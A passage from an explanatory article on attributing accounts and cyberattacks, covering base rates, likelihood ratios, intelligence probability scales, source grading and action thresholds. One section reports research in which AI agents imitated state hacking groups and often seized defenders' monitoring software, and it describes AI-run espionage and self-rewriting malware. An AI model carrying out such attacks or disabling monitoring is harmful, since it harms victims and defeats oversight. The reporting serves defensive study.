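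The material the tool reads can change too. When Qian moved from the original reports to a newer collection, the rankings still helped but the old cut-offs no longer worked. Qian treats resetting the cut-offs for each new collection as required.

### What a vendor should disclose

A buyer can't repeat most of these tests, because the vendor has the test data and often controls the model. The buyer can ask for the following before relying on the tool:

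- the exact model version, prompt, settings and route, and the date of the test
- how the vendor found cases with known answers, and whether the model could have seen them in training
- the number of people with a true match and the number without one
- the cut-off, and whether the vendor chose it on separate cases
- recall, the false match rate and the false positive identification rate, each with counts
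- the share of matches that were right in each band of confidence, and the base rate in that test
- results for lookalikes, for deceptive personas and for the people the tool most often misidentifies
- which changes lead the vendor to repeat the test, and whether it tells customers the new results

If a vendor reports false positive and false negative rates separately, with the counts behind them, a police unit can calculate the tool's precision for its own base rate and see how uncertain the result is. It could not do this with Meta's statement that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators. A vendor that found no errors should still give the number of searches, because a tool with a true error rate of 6% could make no errors in 50 searches.

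## Checking that the evidence points to one actor

An investigator can use a vendor's test results to work out how often a tool is wrong, but not whether a particular match is wrong. Judging that requires examining the clues the match is based on: who else might have left them, whether somebody planted them, and how many of them are independent.

### Who else would leave the same clue

A clue is specific if few other people would leave it. Suppose one group of intruders deletes its victims' backups in 80% of its break-ins. If other intruders do so in 40% of theirs, the likelihood ratio is 2, and deleted backups are only weak evidence of who was responsible. If others do so in only 1%, the ratio is 80.

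The likelihood ratio also depends on whom Dana is compared with. Dana and kestrel_9 both write about the same obscure login system. Suppose that one in 500 of the developer site's million users has posted about it, and that the seller certainly would have. The ratio is then 500 when the alternative is a random developer. But Dana is a security tester, and perhaps one tester in five has posted about that system, so the ratio is only 5 when the alternative is another tester.

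As with a DNA database search, each ratio has to be used with its own starting odds. If the investigator narrows the search to the site's 10,000 testers but still uses a ratio of 500, Dana will look 100 times more likely to be the seller than she is.

### Few threat groups have habits of their own

Analysts who attribute break-ins by tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) need behaviours that are specific to one group. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2026) measured how many groups have any in *Kitten or Panda?*, the published version of *From IOCs to Group Profiles*. They counted a behaviour as group-specific if it was recorded for only one group, using two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia, first separately and then combined. They then added the software flaws that each group had exploited and more techniques taken from threat reports.

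| Source of the profiles | Groups with at least one behaviour of their own |
|---|---|
| ATT&CK, techniques only | 34% |
| ATT&CK, software only | 73% |
| Malpedia, software only | 24% |
| Both catalogues combined | Under 30% |
| Both, plus exploited flaws and more techniques | 36% |

Even with everything added, 64% of the groups had no behaviour unique to them. Software looks like a good clue in ATT&CK, but the figure drops from 73% there to 24% in Malpedia, which is broader. Some tools that look exclusive to one group in ATT&CK are therefore probably used by others too.

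The measure can understate how distinctive a group is because it ignores combinations of behaviours. Ten common habits might occur together in only one group. It can also overstate distinctiveness, because it counts a group as distinctive if it has a single behaviour that no other group shares, even one it rarely uses. That behaviour helps an analyst only if the intruder used it in the intrusion under investigation and left a trace.

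### What language models mistake for evidence

Meng and colleagues, who found models treating the common tool Mimikatz as a sign of a particular attacker, also measured how often their 15 models attributed activity correctly. When choosing from a list of candidate groups, GPT-5 was right 89% of the time and the weakest model 41%. The best score for assigning activity to a campaign was 71%. The right answer was presumably always on the list, so these scores don't measure how models handle an attacker that nobody has catalogued.

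The researchers sorted the models' failures by cause. Three of the causes concern clues that aren't specific, and the percentages show how often people who labelled cases by hand found each one:

- Confounding factors (15.7%): the model treats something that merely accompanies a group, such as a region or a widely shared piece of malware, as proof that the group was responsible.
- Co-mention (4.1%): the model links two names because the same report mentions both.
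- Reused indicators (1.7%): the model assumes that an internet address or domain belongs to one group, although others have used it too.

These rates cover all the threat intelligence tasks in the study, including ones such as recommending software patches, so they are not error rates for attribution.

In one case, an AI system treated two separate campaigns as one. Both attackers had exploited the same flaw in F5 network equipment, used the same publicly available script, and briefly shared internet addresses because they were customers of the same hosting company, which tolerates criminals. The system gave these overlaps more weight than the differences in malware and victims. One group had also copied the other's work schedule as a false flag.

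Meng and colleagues propose a check that an investigator can run without knowing the right answer. They change details that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as the date of the report or the victim's industry, and ask the model again. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on those details. Combining the answers from several altered versions raised GPT-5's accuracy on campaigns from 71% to 76%, and its F1 score for spotting false flags from 0.68 to 0.77.

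The check measures whether an answer is stable, so it can miss a planted clue. If an intruder leaves another group's tool behind, the model will probably name that group regardless of the date on the report.

### Imitating a known group

The catalogues that analysts use to recognise threat groups are public, and an attacker can give them to an AI agent as instructions. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this on simulated networks in *Synthetic APTs* (2026). They told agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate one of five state-linked groups, using that group's ATT&CK page, while an AI defender tried to stop them. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, but the ten on a more carefully divided military network made almost no progress.

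In the successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used were in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The match was closest for APT29, which works for Russia's foreign intelligence service (33 of 41 techniques), and weakest for North Korea's Lazarus Group (21 of 38). Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for state groups, which would make false flags available to anyone with access to a capable model.

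The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Many techniques appear in several groups' profiles, so an agent imitating APT29 might match another group's profile nearly as well. Every agent had a group to imitate, so there is no baseline for how well an agent without one would have matched a profile. Nobody asked human analysts to attribute the attacks, and none of the agents used custom malware or tried to cover their tracks. All the agents ran on the same model, although a preliminary test with different agent software gave similar results for two of the groups.

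The agents' resemblance to one another may matter more. They all began the same way, whichever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten successful attacks, they took over the defenders' own monitoring software, a tactic that was in none of the profiles. An analyst who saw these similarities in several real break-ins might reasonably conclude that one group was responsible, when different groups had used the same AI model. The model would be a common cause, like the hosting company in the F5 case.

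Sophistication also no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, as Anthropic warned in a September 2026 report, partly because methods spread quickly. In November 2025 the company described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of an attack by itself. Less than a year later it had found the same method among every kind of attacker it investigated, and anyone can download software that does much of this. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so they don't show how common highly skilled lone attackers are, but an analyst can no longer assume they are rare.

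Malware may also become less useful as evidence. A Russian-speaking operator in the same report had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its tools, and rewrite any that were caught until they went undetected. An analyst who recognised the group only by its code would have to start again after each rewrite. Anthropic still linked the operator to known Russian espionage by its methods and choice of targets. These are harder to change, since a spy who wants Ukrainian military secrets has to break into places that hold them.

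Writing style is no more reliable, because AI can give two people the same phrasing or imitate one of them. In Meng and colleagues' tests, models assigned documents to a known style correctly between 48% and 64% of the time. If a phrase appears in both Dana's and kestrel_9's posts, the investigator should check whether a popular AI model also uses it often.

### Borrowed identities

An impostor who uses a real person's name leaves evidence that points to someone innocent. North Korean operatives do this to get remote technology jobs, and their wages go to the regime. Okta, which sells login software, has studied more than 130 of these operatives and described two of them in detail.

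One of them, whom Okta calls JJ, had been applying for jobs for two years and used to tell recruiters that he had no LinkedIn profile. In September 2025 he began giving them one. It had almost 200 connections, a link to a realistic page of code on GitHub, and endorsements from people who seemed genuine. The profile belonged to a real person who had recently left the company it listed, and JJ had adopted that person's name. Okta calls the case a "happy false-positive". Its investigators noticed, among other things, that JJ's email address was not the one behind the profile. An analyst who skipped that check might have reported an innocent software developer as a North Korean operative.

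The other, EM, used the identity of a man who had posted a Facebook photo of himself holding an identity document. EM showed employers an almost identical document with a different photo and signature. EM's account of where he had lived and worked didn't match the real man's life, and one of EM's phone numbers was registered in a place that contradicted his story. His GitHub account appeared to contain work from 2011, but GitHub's records dated the earliest work to December 2024. At least one company hired him anyway and welcomed him in a LinkedIn post.

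Okta's other warning signs are less specific. They include a free email address, accounts only on job and coding sites, few LinkedIn connections, an internet phone number and profile pictures that look AI-generated. Okta considers having accounts only on professional sites a strong sign of a fake persona, but gives no figure for how many genuine applicants fit that description. A genuine applicant who avoids social media and sets up a new email address for job hunting would show some of the same signs. The contradictions in EM's story are better evidence because an honest applicant would rarely produce them.

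Impostors also borrow names to look respectable. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it said were part of a pro-Russian operation promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute's website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its contributors, along with scholars who had died before it was founded. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were real academic work credited to the wrong people. A migration article by policy analyst Kate Hooper appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, a food science professor in Melbourne.

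The site also listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, and offered one of her real articles to download. Aaronson told *Fortune* that she had no association of any kind with the institute. OpenAI calls the site the core of a Russian influence operation, so a tool that reads the site and links people who appear together would link her to the operation.

The institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank. It said that other people's use of its name or publications was not in itself "evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". That is correct as a general rule, and the same rule protects Aaronson. Strangers could promote an organisation, or even set up accounts in its name, without its knowledge. But OpenAI's case also rests on the institute's own website, where the wrongly credited articles appeared. After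 OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the credit on the migration article to Hooper.

Some of OpenAI's evidence still leaves many possible actors. Several articles seem to be translations from a Slavic language, since they contain words such as "svetofor", which means traffic light in Russian and several other languages. This suggests that a Slavic speaker prepared the text, but it doesn't show which country the person was in or who was paying.

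### Counting the same clue twice

Okta warns that an employer who asks JJ's supposed workplace whether someone by that name worked there will get a truthful yes. The employer then seems to have two pieces of evidence, the LinkedIn profile and the workplace's confirmation, but both are about the real employee and neither connects that person to the applicant.

Mistakes like this have a large effect on the odds. After the developer site screened its million users and Dana matched, the odds that Dana was kestrel_9 were 1 to 40, or 0.025. Suppose the investigator then notices that Dana and kestrel_9 wrote about the same new software flaw on the same day and called it by the same odd nickname. Only one in 20 comparable security testers wrote about the flaw that day, and only one in 20 used the nickname, so each clue is 20 times as likely if Dana is kestrel_9 as it is otherwise, which is a likelihood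 ratio of 20.

If the investigator treats the clues as independent:

0.025 × 20 × 20 = 10, or a probability of 91%

Now suppose that a newsletter had announced the flaw that morning and invented the nickname. One tester in 20 reads it. Those readers all wrote about the flaw that day and used the nickname, and nobody else did either. The two clues are then really one, which is that Dana and kestrel_9 read the same newsletter:

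0.025 × 20 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%

An investigator who acted on 100 cases like this would expect to be wrong about nine people and would actually be wrong about 67.

Bayes' rule handles this correctly if the investigator asks how much the second clue adds once the first is known:

combined ratio = ratio of the first clue × ratio of the second clue, given the first

Everyone who wrote about the flaw that day used the nickname, so the second ratio is 1. Clues often overlap only partly. If only a third of those people had used the nickname, the second ratio would be 3, the odds would be 1.5, and the probability would be 60%.

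If the tool read those two posts when it compared Dana with kestrel_9, the resemblance may already be part of the reason for the match. Counting it again could add nothing, leaving the probability at about 2.4%. This overlap is easy to miss when the tool explains its match in writing, because the explanation reads like new evidence.

Several sources can also have one origin. Three security firms may name the same group because two of them relied on the third. Twitter apparently restricted accounts in 2018 because Reddit had listed the same usernames, so Twitter's action might have added no evidence beyond Reddit's list. Two AI tools may agree because they run on the same model or read the same mistaken report.

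### Tracing each clue to its origin

Intelligence agencies have formal methods for comparing hypotheses, but an investigator can catch many of these errors with a written list:

1. List the rival explanations before collecting more evidence. For Dana there are at least four. She may be kestrel_9, or kestrel_9 may be somebody else in the same trade. Someone may be copying her, either to frame her or to borrow her reputation. Or a thief may have used her account, as hackers did with Athenia Rodney's.
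2. Follow each clue back to the earliest record of it, such as the original post or login entry, and note who created the record and when. Meng and colleagues suggest requiring a quotation for every link and rejecting any link that rests only on two names appearing together.
3. Combine clues that have the same origin. This includes the tool's explanation, if it describes posts that the investigator is already counting.
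4. For each remaining clue, estimate how likely it would be under each explanation. Put aside any clue that is about equally likely under all of them.
5. Look for evidence that would differ between the explanations still standing, and get it from a source that the persona did not supply. Okta advises employers to ring a reference through the company's main switchboard instead of using a number from the applicant.

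The investigator's list for Dana might look like this:

| Clue | Origin | Who else could have left it |
|---|---|---|
| Both write about the same login system | Posts on the two sites | Many other security testers |
| Both used the nickname on the same day | The newsletter | Any reader of the newsletter |
| The tool says their interests coincide | The same posts | Nobody new, because this repeats the clues above |
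| kestrel_9's forum profile gives Dana's website | kestrel_9 typed it | Anyone who wanted to use her name |
| Both accounts logged in repeatedly from one home connection | Records from both sites, matched by time | Someone in the household, or someone controlling a device there |

The login records are the best evidence, because strangers would seldom share a home connection by chance and the two sites kept their records independently. The website address is weaker evidence, though it looks like the most direct link in the table, because it is only a claim by kestrel_9.

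## Stating the judgment: what intelligence analysis requires

After the investigator traces the clues, someone has to write a conclusion about Dana. The people who act on it will probably never see the posts or the login records, only a sentence or two. Intelligence agencies have rules for writing such sentences, partly because they have seen how badly readers can misunderstand them.

In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged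 from 20% to 80%.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts who state a likelihood must use a fixed set of terms, each with a range of probabilities. This rule is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the US intelligence community's website, dates the standards to 2007 and their latest approval to June 2023. The wording on uncertainty is unchanged from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), since the later amendments concern training and an ombudsman. Britain has a similar scale, the probability yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

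| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
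| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The scales are close but not interchangeable. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London.

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how sound the basis for that estimate is. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is about 50%. If an investigator guesses how many sellers use the developer site and then puts the chance that Dana is kestrel_9 at 73%, the likelihood is higher but the confidence is much lower. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

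British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence. In Dana's case, a count of how many arrested sellers had accounts on the site might raise it.

Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* reports a debate over whether likelihood terms should be used to assign responsibility for past events, as opposed to forecasting. The British yardstick explicitly covers past events. This seems right, since an investigator can be as uncertain about who posted last month's messages as about who will post next month's.

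ODNI also published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018, which ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page describes as a set of best practices and "a simple rubric" for cases with incomplete or contradictory information. The guide separates three things an analyst might identify: the country an operation came from, the device or online persona involved, and the person or organisation that directed it. Its rubric has three levels:

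- High confidence: the evidence as a whole is beyond reasonable doubt, and there is no reasonable alternative.
- Moderate confidence: the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- Low confidence: more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

These levels describe how strongly the evidence favours the conclusion, which is close to a likelihood. Security firms often use "confidence" in the other sense. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence generally means sound argument, consistent and high-quality reporting from several sources, deep expertise and few gaps. Without a definition, readers can't tell which meaning of "high confidence" the writer intended.

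### Whether the scales work

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the directive's terms and asked what probabilities they meant. Without a guide, the answers agreed with the official ranges 32% of the time on average, and offering the table in a separate window or a pop-up made little difference. Putting the range in brackets after the term raised agreement to 66%. An investigator should therefore write "likely (55–80%)" every time, though about a third of readers' interpretations may still not match the range.

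Intelligence analysts can estimate probabilities well. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their main error was being less certain than their record justified, especially on harder and more important questions.

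These results may not apply to attribution. Analysts can find out whether a forecast about an election was right, but they may never find out whether they named the right operator of an account. Twitter learned that it had misattributed 228 Venezuelan accounts only through an outside researcher. Nobody has a comparable record of 1,514 account attributions with known answers.

### Grading the sources

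Under Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, including possible deception and the age of the information. They must also separate what they know from what they assume, and explain what would follow if an assumption were wrong. PHIA, the office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, sets similar standards and expects analysts to include contradictory information that significantly affects a judgment. In Dana's case, the share of sellers with an account on the site is an assumption, so it belongs in the statement next to the result that depends on it.

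The Admiralty system, a common way to grade intelligence, uses a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) for the source and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) for the information. F means the source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means the same for the information's accuracy. Separate grades are useful because unreliable sources are sometimes right and reliable ones are sometimes mistaken.

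The Admiralty system works best if investigators are precise about which claim they are grading. kestrel_9's forum profile lists Dana's website. The forum's database is a good source for the claim that kestrel_9 entered the address, so that claim might be A1 if a second copy of the database has the same entry. The claim that kestrel_9 owns the website comes from kestrel_9, whose reliability nobody can judge, so it might be F6. An investigator who graded the ownership claim A1 would be giving it the grade for the first claim.

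Trend Micro's security unit, TrendAI, has published its own version. In TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, analysts sort evidence under four headings (adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victim), and each type of evidence has a preset grade:

| Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Custom-built program for loading malware | A2 |
| Handle reused across forums | B2 |
| Consistent targeting of one sector | B2 |
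| Single internet address | D4 |

Analysts can't change these grades. They build confidence by gathering evidence in several categories, and confidence does not rise while they can't rule out a rival explanation. A cluster keeps a temporary name beginning with "SHADOW" until a review board approves a permanent one.

The rules on rival explanations and temporary names are sensible safeguards, but the grades are more questionable. In this version, the number reflects how strongly a clue is tied to the attacker. An internet address that TrendAI recorded itself, which it considers the best kind of source, still gets a D, "not usually reliable". It gets that grade because many people could have used the address, but a reader who knows the ordinary scale would misread it.

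Preset grades also don't reflect the details of the case. A reused handle gets a B2 whether it is distinctive, like kestrel_9, or a name thousands of people might choose. TrendAI acknowledges that handles need corroboration, since someone may have bought or imitated one. Twitter apparently sought no corroboration in 2018 when it acted on the usernames in Reddit's list.

TrendAI doesn't publish how the grades turn into a confidence score, what score it requires before naming a threat actor, or how often the method is right in known cases, so a reader can follow the reasoning but can't reproduce a result. TrendAI also has a commercial reason to make the method look rigorous, because the same page promotes its threat intelligence product.

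### Analysis of competing hypotheses

TrendAI tests its conclusions with analysis of competing hypotheses, a method the CIA analyst Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that supports what one already believes. Directive 203 also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, though it doesn't prescribe this method.

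The investigator first lists the explanations and the evidence, including evidence they would expect to find but haven't. Suppose the forum's records also show kestrel_9 answering a buyer while Dana was giving a talk on stage. The investigator then fills in a table one row at a time, checking how well each clue fits every explanation.

| Clue | Dana is kestrel_9 | Another security tester | Someone imitating Dana | Someone else using Dana's account |
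|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both write about the same login system | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Both used the newsletter's nickname | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| kestrel_9's profile gives Dana's website | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Both accounts logged in repeatedly from one home connection | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |
| kestrel_9 answered a buyer during Dana's talk | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Fits |

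The investigator then removes rows that don't help distinguish between the explanations. This eliminates the first two, even though they are the resemblances that led the tool to Dana. Next, the investigator reads down the columns and tries to reject each explanation. Heuer's rule is to favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it, because a clue that fits one explanation may fit all of them. Here there is no evidence against the explanation that someone else, such as a hijacker or a housemate, used Dana's account.

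The investigator then checks how much the conclusion depends on a single clue. If the forum's clock was an hour off, kestrel_9 may have written to the buyer before or after the talk. The only clue left against Dana would be the website, which a careless seller might have typed. The investigator would have to report that both explanations remain open. Finally, the investigator reports how likely each explanation is, including the less likely ones, and says what new evidence would change the ranking. In this case, that would be a check of the forum's clock and the name of whoever pays for the home connection.

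The table leaves out the strength of each piece of evidence and the base rate, both of which Bayes' rule includes. It uses "fits poorly" both for a shared home connection, which is very improbable for strangers, and for the website, which is only a little odd for a guilty seller. Without a row for the base rate, Dana's column would look the same whether she had been a suspect from the start or was one of a million people the tool had screened.

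Experiments on the method have been discouraging:

- Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis*, found that it reduced confirmation bias only in participants without professional experience of analysis.
- Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Analysts trained in it didn't follow all the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.
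- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that analysts who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final probabilities than analysts who used no set method.

In the last of these studies, the researchers also adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A platform could do the same by having several investigators each estimate the probabilities of the four explanations for Dana before discussing them. The table is still worth keeping as a record of the alternatives the investigators considered, but it is weak evidence that their conclusion is accurate.

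### What readers can check in Anthropic's attributions

Governments often leave out the information that these norms call for. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, examined 164 public attributions of cyber operations to other states, made by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan between 2014 and 2023. Only some mentioned evidence or how likely the attribution was to be right. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) argues that governments should publish enough evidence for others to cross-check their accusations.

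AI companies now make similar accusations. In the blog post *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations. The post doesn't define "high confidence" or give evidence for the link to China. The full report, published under the same title, describes the attack in detail but states the Chinese link as a fact, without the confidence level.

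The details don't help a reader test the link. The attackers mostly used open-source security tools, which anyone can download, and the report doesn't name the victims. A state might well want information from technology companies and government agencies, but so might a criminal who planned to sell it. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing denied involvement, and a reader has no way to weigh the denial against the accusation. Anthropic may have had strong evidence that it couldn't publish without revealing how it detects attackers.

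In September 2026 Anthropic used weaker wording and gave more detail. It called its attribution of a Russian espionage operation "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Readers can look up the malware it names and compare its account of attacks through hotel Wi-Fi with Microsoft's July report. A match would support the claim that both companies saw the same operation, but it would not establish that Midnight Blizzard ran it.

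"Consistent with" means only that nothing contradicts the claim. A Russian speaker who attacks Ukrainian ministries could work for any of several Russian services or be a freelancer. Anthropic gives no likelihood or confidence level, so a reader can't tell whether it meant 55% or 95%.

Anthropic's third phrase, "suspected" affiliates of ShinyHunters, marks the link as unproven. The report gives one operator's aliases and a web address that imitated the French police, and outside researchers can follow up on both. But Anthropic also writes that the clusters' approaches and objectives show they are part of the same overall operation, even though they used their own tools and methods. Many extortion gangs steal data and demand payment, so shared objectives are weak evidence of a shared organisation.

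| Anthropic's wording | Likelihood given | Confidence given | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High confidence", Chinese state-sponsored group | None | High, undefined | Nothing that bears on the link to China |
| "Consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard | None | None | Malware names, a handle and Microsoft's report |
| "Suspected" ShinyHunters affiliates | None | None | Aliases and a web address |

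The strongest wording came with the least evidence a reader could check. None of the three would meet the directive's standard for explaining uncertainty. The company isn't bound by that standard, but it could have met it in two short sentences, one giving a likelihood and the other the confidence level and the reason for it.

### Rewriting "match, confidence 0.94"

Suppose the tool's only output about Dana is "match, confidence 0.94". Before any of the later checks, the investigator could write this instead:

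> On 4 March an account-matching tool compared kestrel_9's forum posts with one million developer accounts and returned one match, account D, with a score of 0.94. The vendor has not tested what that score means for sellers on this forum, so it should not be read as a 94% probability. It is likely (55–80%) that one person operates both accounts, with a best estimate of about 60%. Confidence in this estimate is low. The estimate assumes that 30% of sellers have an account on the developer site and that the tool wrongly names a security tester in 10% of searches with no true match. It falls to 32% if 10% of sellers have an account and rises to 79% if 60% do. The source is graded F3 (reliability cannot be judged; possibly true). The tool's written explanation describes the same posts and adds no evidence. The main alternative is that kestrel_9 is another security tester. Someone may also be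 imitating the holder of account D or have taken over the account, since the match does not show who typed the posts. Login records from both sites, or a close second candidate in the tool's results, would change this assessment.

The estimates use the earlier precision formula, with recall at 45% and the false match rate at 5%. The 10% false positive rate is a guess, set at double the original search's rate to allow for Dana's line of work.

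The statement refers to "account D" because its readers don't yet need Dana's name. Under Directive 203, analysts should include personal information only for a specific analytic purpose, and agencies must have procedures for correcting errors in it. The statement is also limited to the first of the five possible claims, that two accounts share an operator.

Neither the directive nor the British guidance of March 2025 has a specific rule for AI output. The directive's requirement to describe sources and methods can cover AI output if the analyst names the model, its version and its tests. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommends that PHIA write guidance for this purpose, including standard terms.

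### When a person checks the tool's answer

People who review an AI system's results may defer to it, and the order in which they see the results can affect their judgment. This matters because platforms often answer criticism of AI by saying that a person reviews the result. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, inserted 3,680 lists of candidates from a computer search into the normal work of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the correct print appeared. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. Examiners also missed correct prints more often when they appeared low on the list.

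The reviewer of Dana's match is in a similar position, and usually sees only one candidate. It would be better to show the reviewer several candidates in random order, without scores, and record their judgment before revealing the scores and the tool's choice.

Familiarity with AI affects how much people defer to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off as knowledge increased. A short training course could therefore make moderators trust AI more than they did before.

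The decision-makers in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* were more willing to trust AI results when other sources they could interpret agreed. This is a good instinct if the other sources are independent, but a moderator who reads the posts the tool selected and finds them similar has mostly repeated the tool's comparison.

### Rules written for policymakers

One objection is that these norms were made for intelligence analysts, who inform officials who must decide something even when the evidence is poor. Directive 203 therefore tells analysts to be timely and not to avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong. This advice suits someone briefing a president about a possible attack, but a platform that followed it when banning people would ban many people who had done nothing wrong. The directive doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information. Police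 analysts in England and Wales have a separate guide, the College of Policing's *Intelligence management APP* (2025), which a national group of police analysts was reviewing in October 2025.

An official who doubts an assessment can question the analyst or ask another agency, but Dana may not know that an assessment exists. The vocabulary of intelligence analysis could also make a weak case look official. "Likely" may sound like enough to act on, but if investigators made 100 such judgments, each with a 60% chance of being right, about 40 would be wrong.

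The Cipher Brief's *Attributing the Russian Cyberattack* defends probabilistic reasoning as the most honest and useful approach to attribution, because investigators can seldom get courtroom-quality evidence from an uncooperative country. That argument applies to accusations against states, but it is weaker in Dana's case, where a platform that lacks evidence against her can usually wait, watch the account or ask for more records.

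But the norms expose weak reasoning, whatever the statement is for. In the earlier newsletter example, counting one clue twice raised the probability that Dana was kestrel_9 from 33% to 91%, or from "unlikely" to "very likely". A reader who saw only "very likely" would have no reason to object, but if the statement also said that the judgment rests on a shared nickname and a shared date, the reader could ask where the nickname came from.

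## Deciding what a match justifies doing

The written statement about Dana gives a likelihood, but someone at the developer site still has to choose a response. The site could keep checking quietly, freeze her account for a few days, close it, publish her name or call the police. The choice depends on how likely the match is to be right, how much good the response would do if it is, and how much harm it would do if it isn't.

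### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the match is right, B the benefit of acting against a true threat actor, and C the harm of acting against an innocent person. On average, acting does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of C to B matters. In odds, the rule is to act when the odds exceed C divided by B.

A site with several possible responses should judge each one only by what it adds to the next milder one. For example, a hold already keeps a thief out of the account, so the benefit of a suspension is only what it achieves that a hold doesn't. The table sets B to 1 at each step. The values of C are assumptions, and a C of 9 means wrongly closing an account does nine times as much harm as rightly closing one does good.

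| Response | C | Threshold | Screening match (2.4%) | Search match (73%) | Search match plus one clue (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary hold | 1 | 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension | 9 | 90% | No | No | Yes |
| Public naming, or a police referral that may lead to a search | 99 | 99% | No | No | No |

When the investigator searched for kestrel_9 and found Dana, the match had a 73% chance of being right, or odds of 2.7 to 1, which justifies only a hold. Suppose both accounts also stopped posting for the same two weeks, which would happen by chance with only one in 20 comparable security testers. The tool compared what the accounts posted but not when, so this clue is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 20. It raises the odds to 54 to 1, or a 98% chance, which is enough to suspend the account but not to name Dana.

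If the site had found Dana by screening all its users, the match would have only a 2.4% chance of being right, which justifies only more checking. The same clue would raise that chance to 33%, which is still too low to justify a hold. The site should first check public posts and the tool's next-best matches, because reading Dana's private messages would harm her too.

The 73% estimate depends partly on how many sellers are assumed to have an account on the site. In the written statement, it ranged from 32% to 79% as that assumption varied. At 32%, the match alone doesn't justify even a hold, and the match and the extra clue together barely justify a suspension. If the choice of response depends on an unchecked assumption, the site should check it or choose the milder response.

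The last step, from odds of 54 to 1 to the 99 to 1 required for naming, needs a different kind of evidence, even though on paper a weak clue with a likelihood ratio of less than 2 would be enough. The match is about whether two accounts share an operator, while publishing a name or calling the police accuses a person. If there is a 5% chance that someone else controls Dana's account, the probability that Dana is the seller can't exceed 95%, however closely the two accounts resemble each other. To get past that limit, the investigator needs evidence of who was using the account, such as a device or a payment record.

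### What the numbers leave out

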